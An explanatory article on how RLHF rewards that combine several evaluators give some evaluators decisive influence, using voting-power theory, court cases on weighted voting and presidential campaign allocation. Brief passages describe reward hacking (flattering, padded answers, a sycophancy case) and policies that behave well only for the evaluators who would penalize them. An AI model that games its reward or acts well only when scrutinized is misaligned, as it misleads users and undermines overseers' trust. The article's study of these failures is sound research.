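# Do policies trained on combined judgments learn to satisfy only the decisive evaluators?

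## What would it mean for a trained policy to target some of its evaluators?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tact or clarity. People compare answers, a second model turns the comparisons into a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. In newer variants, language models or automatic checks do some of the judging.

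The reward usually combines judgments from several sources, such as multiple raters, scoring models or a long list of criteria, but the training algorithm receives only one number per answer. Some of those judgments may affect the number more than others. If so, training could produce a model that satisfies the more influential judgments and neglects the rest.

### From a judgment to a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It is written $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of producing response $y$ to prompt $x$. An evaluator is any source of judgment that enters the reward, whether a human rater, a user, a model acting as judge, or even one criterion on a scoring sheet.

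Human judgments mostly arrive as pairwise preferences. A rater sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, note that people often find this much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. Raters cannot keep up with the number of responses that training generates, though, so developers fit a reward model to their choices. This is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single score, $r(x,y)$. The standard way to fit it is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, which ties the chance of a preference to the gap between two scores:

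$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

A response has a 50% chance of being chosen over another with the same score, about 73% if it leads by one point, and about 88% if it leads by two. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding ten points to every response leaves these chances the same. Fitting means finding the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable.

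Best-of-n selection is the simplest use of a reward model, and it leaves the policy unchanged. The policy produces n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one.

Policy-gradient training does change it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, builds the whole family of algorithms on one expression for the change in the model's parameters $\theta$:

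$$\Delta\theta \propto A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction that makes response $y$ more probable. $A$ is a single number that measures how good the response was, often its reward minus the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. The update makes the response more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all the sampled responses to a prompt earn the same reward, $A$ is zero for each of them, so their rewards don't change the policy.

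Most RLHF implementations also restrain the policy with a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to that copy. According to Lambert, the penalty remains the most popular restraint as of 2026, but many developers of reasoning models have dropped it, since those models train for longer and on rewards that are harder to exploit.

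### When reward and quality come apart

The restraint exists because a reward model only approximates the true usefulness of a response. Liu and colleagues distinguish the learned reward from this true usefulness, which nobody observes directly. Optimization makes responses with a high learned reward more likely, including some that the reward model overrates. These may be of a kind that was rare in the comparison data, so good accuracy on that data offers little protection.

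Reward hacking means gaining reward in ways the designers would not endorse. Common cases include padded, overconfident or flattering answers. Lambert cites an example of flattery from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which, after an April 2025 update, responded with admiration to a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet". Overoptimization is the stage of training when the measured reward still rises but true quality falls.

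To study overoptimization, researchers need a measure of "true" quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set the usual design, in which a fixed "gold" reward model stands in for the human raters and a proxy reward model learns from its labels. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose at first, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and then declined. A KL penalty gave a higher proxy score at a given divergence but no measurable gain in the gold score. That result comes from one experimental setup, but it is a reason not to assume that the penalty prevents overoptimization.

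*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examined how the achievable gain in true reward depends on the amount of preference data. The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted divergence. Because the formula uses the logarithm of $M$, each tenfold increase in data justifies only a fixed amount of extra divergence.

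All of this work assumes one true standard that the reward approximates well or badly. With several evaluators, training can fail in a different way. The combined reward can measure exactly what its designers specified, and rise as they hoped, while responses keep getting worse by the standards of some evaluators.

### Where several judgments become one

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes a pipeline in which several raters judge the same output and developers combine their verdicts before fitting the reward model. If, for example, seven of ten raters prefer response A, developers can record only that A won, which discards the other three raters' judgments, or they can record the share, 0.7, which preserves the fact that some raters did not prefer A.

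Often each comparison has only one judgment, so there is nothing to combine at this step. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers usually collected one label per comparison to cover more comparisons, even though judgments varied a good deal. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Shared instructions do not remove this disagreement. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers themselves agreed on only about 60% of choices among four texts, where random guessing would give 25%.

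When each comparison has one label, the judgments are combined during fitting, because a single scoring function must fit choices by people with different tastes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for whatever affected a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, including the rater's identity. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard fitting implicitly ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of winning against the alternatives.

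Merging can also happen later, when several trained reward models score the same response. Liu and colleagues describe the basic ensemble, which uses the average of the models' scores as the reward. More cautious variants subtract a penalty when the reward estimate looks uncertain.

Rubrics combine several judgments within a single judge. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, and a language model checks the response against it. Each criterion works as a separate evaluator, even though one model does all the scoring. Lambert reproduces a rubric with ten criteria for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. The criteria range from "exactly five distinct artifacts" to consistency of style, and tags mark some as hard rules and others as principles. Other rubrics use numerical weights, such as one to five for desirable features and minus one or minus two for common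 mistakes.

The last place is ordinary use, where users rate answers and also leave indirect signs, such as asking for a new answer or closing the tab. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its customers' feedback. Most of the customers come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users gain a little, but the few who needed the information lose a great deal. The case is hypothetical, but every step follows from how the method works.

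### Panels and populations

In one arrangement, a whole panel judges each response. If the evaluators give scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the reward is $f(s_1, \dots, s_n)$, where $f$ is an aggregation rule such as a mean, a minimum or a majority vote. Ensembles and rubrics work like this. When two evaluators apply conflicting criteria to the same response, changing it to raise one score lowers the other.

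In the other arrangement, each response goes to one evaluator drawn from a population, as with user feedback. The policy has to compromise only if it cannot tell the evaluators apart. If evaluator $i$ is drawn with probability $p_i$ and nothing in the prompt indicates who it will be, the expected reward of a response is $\sum_i p_i\, s_i(x,y)$, the same as a panel's weighted mean with weights $p_i$. If something in the prompt helps identify the evaluator, the policy can give different evaluators different responses.

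*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with three equally common types of user who want summaries of different lengths. Type A strongly favors long ones, type B strongly favors short ones, and type C slightly prefers medium ones. The last two columns follow from the paper's numbers.

| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Mean | Minimum |
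|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |

If the three types form a panel and we ignore the KL penalty, a mean rewards short and long summaries equally and medium ones less, so type C never gets its favorite. Type C has the same weight in the mean as the other types, but its preference is worth one point, while each of theirs is worth four. Under a minimum, the medium summary scores highest.

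Suppose the types now arrive one at a time. If the policy cannot distinguish them, its best average is again 1.33. If it can, it gives A a long summary, B a short one and C a medium one, for an average of 3, and no type has to compromise. Shirali and colleagues treat a single compromise policy as essential when user types remain unknown once the model is in use, and they take the average reward across types as its natural goal.

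Pooled labels are a mixed case because the reward model is fitted to labels from many raters, but the policy is trained against a single evaluator, the reward model, which has no information about who supplied which label. Tailoring can increase reward only to the extent that the prompt itself reveals something about the person asking, as when a student's question about how to afford college suggests something about their finances.

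### Three claims and the evidence each needs

The idea that a policy targets some of its evaluators contains three claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

Unequal influence means that some evaluators affect the combined reward more than others. An evaluator has influence when its judgment varies with the policy's responses and a change in that judgment would change the combined reward. Researchers can test for this without a finished training run by varying one evaluator's judgment, holding the others fixed, and measuring how much the reward changes. They also need to measure how much that evaluator's scores vary across the responses the policy produces.

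Learned neglect means that training raises the combined reward while some evaluators' scores stagnate or fall because those evaluators have little influence. The combined reward alone cannot show this, so the evidence has to include each evaluator's score over the course of training. A flat score proves little by itself, because the policy may have satisfied the evaluator from the start or may be unable to do what the evaluator rewards. The convincing test is a second run that changes only the evaluator's influence, making it larger. If the evaluator's score then rises, low influence was the cause. Unequal influence does not always lead to neglect, because when evaluators agree, training the policy to satisfy one also helps it satisfy the others.

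Whether it is a fault for a policy to neglect some raters depends on what their judgments were for. Coyne distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own views to new cases, raters who supply evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority because they represent a wider public. If raters stand in for the designers, a lone dissenter may have made a mistake, and a policy that ignores the mistake is doing well. The same dissent among representatives of the public may be a minority's view, and ignoring it is much harder to defend.

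A policy targets conditionally if its responses differ according to cues about who will judge them. Testing for this means keeping the request the same, changing the cue, and comparing the responses. The difference should match what the indicated evaluator rewards. It should also be absent before training, or at least smaller, since a pretrained model already adapts to its reader in many ways. A policy can neglect an evaluator while treating everyone alike, and it can target conditionally without neglecting anyone, as in the summaries that suit each type. The worrying combination of targeting and neglect is a policy that behaves well only for the evaluators who would penalize it, which experiments with simulated user feedback have looked for.

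"Target" does not imply an intention in any of these claims. Suppose two equally weighted evaluators score four responses. The first gives 0.1, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, and the second gives 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Best-of-n selection on the mean picks the second response, which is the first evaluator's favorite and ties for the second evaluator's lowest score. The first evaluator determines the choice because its scores vary more, although the procedure involves no learning and does not represent either evaluator. Policy-gradient training builds the same preference into the model's parameters over many updates, using a single combined reward that does not record which evaluator's judgment changed it. Conditional targeting does require the policy to react to cues about the evaluator, but a habit of answering differently to different wording is enough for that, even without a plan.

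## Which evaluators are decisive under each way of combining judgments?

The aggregation rule determines how much each judgment can change the combined reward. Write the rule as $F(r_1, \dots, r_n)$, where $r_i$ is evaluator $i$'s score. Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ in small steps, and each step changes every score a little. By the chain rule of calculus, the effect on the combined reward is a sum with one term per evaluator:

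$$\nabla_\theta F = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial r_i}\,\nabla_\theta r_i$$

Evaluator $i$'s weight, $\partial F/\partial r_i$, is the rate at which the combined reward $F$ rises as the evaluator's score $r_i$ rises and the other scores stay fixed. An evaluator is pivotal if a change in its judgment would change the combined reward. An evaluator's responsiveness, $\nabla_\theta r_i$, is how much its score changes when the policy's parameters $\theta$ change. Its influence is the product of its weight and its responsiveness, so influence is zero if either is zero.

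Language models complicate this slightly, because they sample discrete text and no smooth path leads from one response to the next. Training changes the probabilities of responses instead. If the responses to a prompt earn similar scores, with averages $\bar r_i$, then $F$ is nearly a straight line over that range. The number $A$ that multiplies each policy-gradient update is then approximately

$$A(x,y) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial r_i}\,\bigl(r_i(x,y) - \bar r_i\bigr)$$

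A response therefore becomes more likely if it scores above average with the evaluators that carry weight. The equation is exact for a mean or weighted mean, but it can fail for other rules when responses differ a lot. In that case, only computing $F$ for each response is reliable.

### Five rules and four responses

Suppose raters A, B and C score a response 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The table shows the weights obtained by differentiating each rule. Here $\mu$ is the mean score and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the scores (with $n-1$ in the denominator).

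| Rule | Weight of evaluator $i$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $1/n$ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Weighted mean, with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | the chosen weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Median | 1 for the middle score, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum | 1 for the lowest score, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean minus variance, $\mu - \lambda\sigma^2$, with $\lambda = 1$ | $\frac{1}{n} - \frac{2\lambda(r_i - \mu)}{n-1}$ | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.63 |

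With an even number of evaluators, the median is the average of the two middle scores, so each gets a weight of one half.

The variance penalty lowers the reward when evaluators disagree, so it moves weight from satisfied evaluators to dissatisfied ones. A large penalty can make a weight negative. At $\lambda = 2$, A's weight is −0.27, so the policy would gain reward by lowering A's score, which would bring the three scores closer together.

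These weights describe small changes. Three edits to the response show what happens with larger ones. Edit X raises C's score to 0.5. Edit Y raises B's to 0.6. Edit Z also raises B's to 0.6 but lowers A's to 0.6 and C's to zero. For majority approval, a rater approves any response they score at least 0.55, and the reward is 1 if two of the three approve.

| Response | A | B | C | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus variance | Majority approval |
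|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Edit X | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Edit Y | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Edit Z | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.28 | 1 |

X wins under the mean because it brings the largest total gain. X also wins under the minimum, where Y earns nothing. Under the median and majority approval, X earns nothing, although it more than doubles C's score. Y and Z earn the same under both of these rules, even though Z makes the response worse for two of the three raters. If the policy happens to find Z more easily than Y, training will reinforce Z.

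Unlike majority approval, the median can reward an improvement that doesn't move any evaluator's score across the approval threshold. For example, an edit that moves B from 0.50 to 0.54 raises the median by 0.04 but leaves the majority verdict unchanged. Majority approval is a step function, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and we have to use probabilities to find the evaluators' weights under a vote.

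### A minimum puts all the weight on the harshest evaluator

A minimum uses only the lowest score, regardless of why it is low. C may have noticed a serious flaw or may give low scores to everything. If C added 0.4 to every score, the original response would have scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, and B would become the decisive rater. Under a mean, the same shift would raise every response's combined score by about 0.13 and leave their order unchanged.

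The overall level of a Bradley–Terry reward model's scores is arbitrary. If developers take the minimum score across an ensemble without first putting the models on a common scale, the model whose scores happen to be lowest overall can determine the result.

Using the minimum can also lead a policy to neglect the evaluators who are easier to please. A response with scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 earns a higher reward than the original, although A's score has dropped by half a point. If C's score instead rises to 0.5 while the other original scores stay the same, it ties with B's, and from then on the reward rises only when both scores do. If no change to the response can raise C's score, the reward stays at 0.2 however much A's and B's scores improve. Experiments are needed to determine how well worst-case training works against real reward models, since this can't be derived from the algebra.

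Designers can also choose something between a mean and a minimum. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, imagine an adversary who may shift probability toward the lower scores in an ensemble but pays a price, $\tau$, for each unit of KL divergence. The reward that remains is

$$-\tau \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-r_i/\tau}\right)$$

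The gradient of the soft minimum weights each evaluator in proportion to $e^{-r_i/\tau}$. For A, B and C, the weights are 24%, 32% and 44% at $\tau = 1$, and 9%, 24% and 67% at $\tau = 0.3$. At $\tau = 0.1$, C has 95% of the weight. The soft minimum approaches the mean when $\tau$ is very large and the minimum when $\tau$ is near zero.

The mean minus a variance penalty approximates this formula, with $\lambda = 1/(2\tau)$, and is exact when the scores follow a normal distribution. Hahami and colleagues point out that at small $\tau$ the approximation can fall below the lowest score in the ensemble, which no weighting of the actual scores could justify. In the example, this happens when $\tau$ is below 0.15. The exact formula also never produces a negative weight.

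The argument for caution treats the members of an ensemble as uncertain estimates of one true reward, so a low score from one member suggests that the others may be wrong. The formula works the same way when the evaluators apply different criteria, and it then gives the most weight to the strictest one.

### In a vote, weight becomes the chance of a tie

Suppose an odd number of raters vote independently, and rater $i$ approves with probability $p_i$. The chance that a majority approves splits into two cases:

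$$P(\text{pass}) = p_i\,P(\text{pass} \mid i \text{ approves}) + (1 - p_i)\,P(\text{pass} \mid i \text{ rejects})$$

Because the raters are independent, the two conditional probabilities depend only on the other raters. The derivative with respect to $p_i$ is therefore the difference between them:

$$\frac{\partial P(\text{pass})}{\partial p_i} = P(\text{pass} \mid i \text{ approves}) - P(\text{pass} \mid i \text{ rejects})$$

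Rater $i$'s vote changes the result only when the others are tied, so this difference equals the probability of a tie among the others, called the rater's pivot probability. It serves the same purpose here as $\partial F/\partial r_i$ did for scores. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, prove a general version that also covers other voting rules.

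With three raters, where rater $i$ approves with probability $p_i$, the chance that a majority approves is $p_1p_2 + p_2p_3 + p_3p_1 - 2p_1p_2p_3$. The derivative with respect to $p_1$ is $p_2(1-p_3) + p_3(1-p_2)$, the chance that exactly one of the other two approves. If the approval probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, this chance is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ for the middle rater and $0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50$ for each of the others. Raising the middle rater's approval probability by one percentage point therefore adds 0.82 points to the chance of passing, while the same increase for either of the others adds 0.50 points.

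A rater's pivot probability does not depend on how likely that rater is to approve. The middle rater matters most here because the other two usually disagree. Under other voting rules, different raters matter most, as the following table shows for the same three raters.

| Approvals needed | Rater at 0.9 | Rater at 0.5 | Rater at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| At least two | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
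| At least one | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Requiring unanimous approval is the voting counterpart of taking the minimum score, since the rater least likely to approve is by far the most pivotal. If one approval is enough, the most lenient rater is the most pivotal.

Responsiveness can widen these differences. Suppose each rater's approval probability follows the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model as the response improves by that rater's standards. The slope at approval probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for the middle rater and 0.09 for the other two. Multiplying each slope by the rater's pivot probability under majority rule gives an influence of 0.205 for the middle rater and 0.045 for each of the others. A policy would gain more than four times as much from a small improvement for the middle rater as from an equal one for either of the others.

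### The Banzhaf index

The Banzhaf index is a voter's pivot probability when every voter approves with probability one half. All $2^{n-1}$ combinations of the other voters' choices are then equally likely, so the index is the fraction of them in which the voter's choice decides the result. With three voters and majority rule, each voter has an index of one half.

According to Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, the British geneticist Lionel Penrose published the idea in 1946, but other researchers largely forgot it. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reinvented it in 1965 while arguing that weighted voting did not give citizens equal representation. His first article counted the combinations in which a legislator could change the outcome, and it disclaimed any assumption about how likely each combination was. Felsenthal and Machover object that without such an assumption,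 Banzhaf could not justify counting all combinations equally.

Banzhaf's followers later rescaled the index so that the voters' figures add up to one. That version can mislead anyone who wants to know how strongly a voter can affect the result. Felsenthal and Machover compare two four-member committees in which a proposal needs three votes. Only three members can vote in the first, while all four can vote in the second. Giving the fourth member a vote raises each original voter's chance of being decisive from 1/4 to 3/8, but lowers their rescaled index from 1/3 to 1/4. The unscaled figure is the relevant one for a policy in training because it is the derivative of the pass probability.

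### A large weight need not bring power, and a small one may

The best-known example of the difference between voting weight and voting power is the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, New York, whose members cast different numbers of votes. In the textbook version, the six members have 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a measure needs 16 of the 30 to pass. Any two of the three largest members have at least 16 votes together, but one of them with all three of the smallest has at most 14. The three smallest members therefore never change the result, and each has a Banzhaf index of zero, although together they hold a sixth of the votes. Each of the three largest has an index of one half, including the one with only 7 votes.

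The board's actual rule was different. In *Franklin v. Mandeville*, a New York court ruling on the board, Geiler (1968) set out the figures in use from 1962. The county charter barred any town from casting more than half of the total vote, so the two supervisors from Hempstead, the largest town, each had to give up five votes. That left the members with 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes. The ten lost votes still counted toward the total of 125, so a majority required 63 votes.

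If the board had required a majority of the 115 votes that members could cast, which is 58, the three smallest members would again have had no power. But the quota was 63, so Hempstead's two supervisors, with 62 votes between them, were one short, and a city with two votes could make up the difference. The Banzhaf indexes were 15/32 for each Hempstead supervisor, 11/32 and 7/32 for the next two members, and 3/32 for each of the two small cities. On the rescaled index, each city had 5.6% of the power with 1.7% of the votes that members could cast.

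New York's highest court had already applied the same reasoning in 1967, when it held that a legislator with 60% of the votes would have all of the power wherever a simple majority was enough (recounted by Spatt, 1993, in *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs*). Designers who want voting power to match a target have to work backward from that target to the weights. Procaccia and Tucker-Foltz (2026) study this inverse problem, using the 21-member board of Ontario County, New York, as their case.

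When a reward combines several criteria, the influence of each one depends on whether there is a cutoff. If the reward is the weighted mean itself, a criterion with 10% of the weight always has 10% of the weight in the gradient, so the Nassau problem cannot arise. If the developer converts the weighted mean into a pass or a fail, the same criterion may decide the result often or never, depending on the pass mark and the other weights.

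### Pivotality changes during training

Weights under a mean are constant, but pivot probabilities change as the policy changes. Suppose the three raters again approve at rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and training raises the middle rate to 0.9. Under majority rule, the chance of passing rises from 0.50 to 0.83, but the third rater's pivot probability falls from 0.50 to 0.18 because the other two now usually agree. The third rater's approval now affects the result less often, so training that already neglects this rater can come to neglect it further. Under unanimity, the third rater's pivot probability instead rises from 0.45 to 0.81.

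The effect is much stronger in large panels. *The pivotal set of a Boolean function* (2024) gives the chance that a given one of $n$ voters is pivotal under majority rule, when everyone votes at random, as roughly $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$. For 101 raters, that chance is about 8%, but it falls to about 1% if each rater approves with probability 0.6, and to about one in 77,000 at 0.7. At 0.7, nearly every response passes, so the reward hardly varies and provides little training signal for the policy to satisfy any rater further.

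When a majority vote is close, a slight improvement for every rater raises the chance of passing far more than a large improvement for one rater. *On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals* (Kalai and Lifshitz, 2025) uses Russo's lemma: if all approval probabilities rise together, the pass probability rises at a rate equal to the sum of the individual pivot probabilities. With 101 raters, each 50% likely to approve, that sum is about eight, so one extra percentage point of approval from everyone adds about eight points to the chance of passing.

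Kalai and Lifshitz also describe a rule under which one voter can go from nearly total control to almost none. With $n$ voters, the majority decides unless the margin is smaller than $n^{2/3}$, in which case a single judge decides. For 1,000 voters, that threshold is 100 votes. If everyone votes at random, the margin falls below the threshold more than 99% of the time, so the judge's Banzhaf index is close to one. If each voter approves with probability 0.6, the expected margin is 200, and the judge decides less than 0.1% of the time. A developer who asks an expert to settle only the close cases is using a similar rule. The expert's standards would shape the policy early in training, then stop affecting the reward once most of the panel approved, whether or not the policy had met them.

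### Raters who vote alike

Independence is a strong assumption for raters who follow the same instructions or for reward models trained on the same data. Suppose three raters each approve half of all responses, but two of them always vote the same way. The third rater's pivot probability is then zero instead of one half, because the other two never disagree. The matching pair decides every case, even though all three raters have equal weight.

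American judges objected to the Banzhaf index partly for this kind of reason. In 1989 the Supreme Court called it "an unrealistic approach" to judging whether citizens have an equal voice, and the complaint Spatt describes includes this passage. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) provides better evidence. The researchers analyzed 499,009 votes on an online platform of Germany's Pirate Party, where members could delegate their votes, so some people cast many at once. They measured how often each voter could have changed the result alone and compared this with the predictions of several power indexes.

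The Banzhaf index, which treats voters as independent, had a squared error of 1.32. The Shapley–Shubik index, which assumes that all voters approve a given proposal with the same probability but that this probability varies between proposals, had an error of 0.90. Both indexes assume an average approval rate of one half, but members approved about 71% of proposals. Correcting this rate raised the error to 2.22 when voters were treated as independent and lowered it to 0.63 when they shared an approval probability. The two indexes with a shared probability also fit much better on a second measure. In these data, modeling the correlation between votes mattered more for fit than matching the average approval rate.

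In the panel of 101 raters, for example, almost no verdict is close when each rater independently approves a response with 70% probability. If all raters instead share an approval rate that varies evenly between zero and one across responses, some responses divide the panel and others please or displease nearly everyone. Averaging the pivot probability over all these rates, as in Kalai and Lifshitz's formula for the Shapley–Shubik index, gives 1/101, or about 1%. Responses to real prompts also vary in quality, so a pivot probability calculated from average approval rates alone can be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

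### A fitted reward model turns the step into a slope

An election chooses among fixed candidates, but a reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) treats this as a basic difference between voting and preference learning. A function fitted to a sample of judgments rarely reproduces a sharp threshold.

Suppose the scores of raters A, B and C vary independently between occasions, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a developer fits a reward model to many of the panel's verdicts. A well-fitted model will then estimate the chance that a majority scores the response at 0.55 or higher.

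| Response | Average scores of A, B, C | Verdict without noise | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Edit X | 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Edit Y | 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Edit Z | 0.6, 0.6, 0.0 | 1 | 0.48 |

Y and Z no longer tie, because A's approval is less certain at 0.6 than at 0.8. X now earns a higher reward than Z, because C sometimes approves at 0.5. C's drop from 0.2 to zero under Z still barely lowers the policy's reward, because C would almost certainly reject the response either way. With smoothing, raters have influence mainly when they are near the threshold.

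The outcome also depends on what the developer records. If each rater's vote enters the data separately, the fitted reward estimates the average approval rate, and each rater's approval probability has a weight of $1/n$ however the others vote. Pooling pairwise comparisons this way produces the Borda ranking. Individual votes still don't record how strongly a rater prefers a response. Hahami and colleagues note that standard Bradley–Terry training turns preferences of 0.51 and 0.99 into the same label.

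## Do election campaigns concentrate on decisive voters?

Pivot probabilities indicate whose approval a perfect optimizer would try hardest to win. A real optimizer may fail to identify those people, or may benefit from winning over others. US presidential campaigns are the best-documented test, because researchers can count candidates' visits and ads in each place and compare those counts with where votes could have changed the result.

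A US presidential candidate needs 270 of 538 electoral votes to win. Every state except Maine and Nebraska awards all of its electoral votes to the candidate who wins the most popular votes there. The election is therefore a weighted vote among states, with a separate vote inside each one. Extra support in a state changes who becomes president only if it changes who wins that state and the state's electoral votes change who wins the election.

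### Swing voters or core supporters

The standard model of how parties court voters is about money. Lindbeck and Weibull (1987), in *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition*, describe two parties that promise taxes and transfers to different groups. Whatever one group receives, the others must pay for. Voters care about their own income and about everything else the parties stand for, and the parties can only estimate this second preference. Each party maximizes its expected lead in votes. In equilibrium both make the same promises, which satisfy one condition for every group $k$:

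$$\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k} v_i'(c_i)\,f_i(0) = \lambda$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of voters in the group, and $v_i'(c_i)$ is the value of an extra dollar to voter $i$, whose income after taxes and transfers is $c_i$. The term $f_i(0)$ measures how likely the voter is to be indifferent between the parties when both make the same promises. Since $\lambda$ is the same for all groups, an extra dollar wins the same expected number of votes whichever group receives it.

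Swing voters do best if groups of voters value money alike and differ only in which party they lean toward and how strongly. Suppose three groups of equal size would vote for the first party with probabilities of 88%, 50% and 12% if both parties made the same promises. If votes follow a logistic curve and the value of money is logarithmic, each group's final income is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability of voting for the first party. With an average income of 100, both parties promise to leave the middle group with 163 and the other two with about 68 each. The middle group gains only because its votes respond more to promises, since the parties count every vote equally and no vote in this model is more pivotal than another.

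Cox and McCubbins (1986) predicted the opposite. In their model, candidates who dislike risk favor their core supporters, whose reactions they can predict best. Larcinese, Snyder and Testa (2010), in *The Political Economy of Public Spending*, describe another reason to favor core supporters. When turnout is low, benefits may work mainly by getting people to vote, which helps a party most where its supporters are concentrated.

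Dixit and Londregan (1996), in *The determinants of success of special interests in redistributive politics*, derive both predictions from one model. If the parties are equally good at delivering benefits to every group, both court the swing voters, but if each party delivers more effectively to its own supporters, it may favor them instead. Even then, a party may do best by taxing its core supporters and spending the proceeds on other voters, as Dixit and Londregan (1994) note in an earlier version of the paper.

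### States that are decisive and close

Pivotality enters with Strömberg (2008), in *How the Electoral College Influences Campaigns and Policy*. Candidates in this model maximize their chance of winning the election, not their expected number of votes, and decide how many days $d_s$ to spend in each state $s$. The best plan satisfies

$$Q_s\,u'(d_s) = \lambda$$

where $u'(d_s)$ is the extra support that one more day would win in the state, and $Q_s$ is the rate at which extra support there raises the chance of becoming president. If support grows with the logarithm of the days spent, a candidate should divide the days among states in proportion to $Q_s$.

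$Q_s$ closely tracks the probability that a state is decisive in the Electoral College and has a close vote. In *The Electoral College and Presidential Resource Allocation* (2001), an unfinished early version, Strömberg checked this by simulating a million elections for each presidential race from 1988 to 2000. In the simulations based on polls from September 2000, Florida was among the five states most likely to be decisive with a margin under two percentage points, each with a probability between 2.2% and 3.4%. Florida then decided the election by 537 votes.

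Both conditions have to hold in the same election, so an evenly divided state is not always the best target. Suppose the Republicans lead 60–40 nationally. If the race tightens enough for the Democrats to have a chance, a state that was tied will probably have become safely Democratic. By the draft's estimates, the most valuable states per electoral vote would be those where the Republicans lead about 55–45.

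Actual campaign visits followed the model closely in 2000 and 2004, with a correlation of 0.9 across states in both years. Some of this fit comes from state size, since a candidate who visited large states more often would also match the model fairly well. The early draft therefore compared actual and predicted visits per electoral vote. The correlation was still 0.81 in 2000, but only 0.58 in 1992, 0.25 in 1988 and 0.12 in 1996. Strömberg suggests that 1988 and 1996 fit poorly because the races were lopsided. Candidates in such races may have goals other than winning, and it is harder to work out which states matter.

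Campaign archives support the first of these explanations. Goux (2010) studied records of the campaigns from 1960 to 2004 in *The Battleground State* and found that strategists also cared about goals such as a national mandate. They usually ranked states into several levels of priority rather than simply dividing them into battlegrounds and the rest.

California and New York received 12% and 10% of candidate visits in 1976 but none in 2020, according to *The Electoral College* (Strömberg, 2024), a guide to the research. Inequality in visits per voter more than doubled over the same period. Strömberg attributes this to more states leaning heavily toward one party and to better polls that identify those states earlier. Giving each state electoral votes in proportion to its voters would barely reduce the inequality, because most of it comes from the winner-take-all rule.

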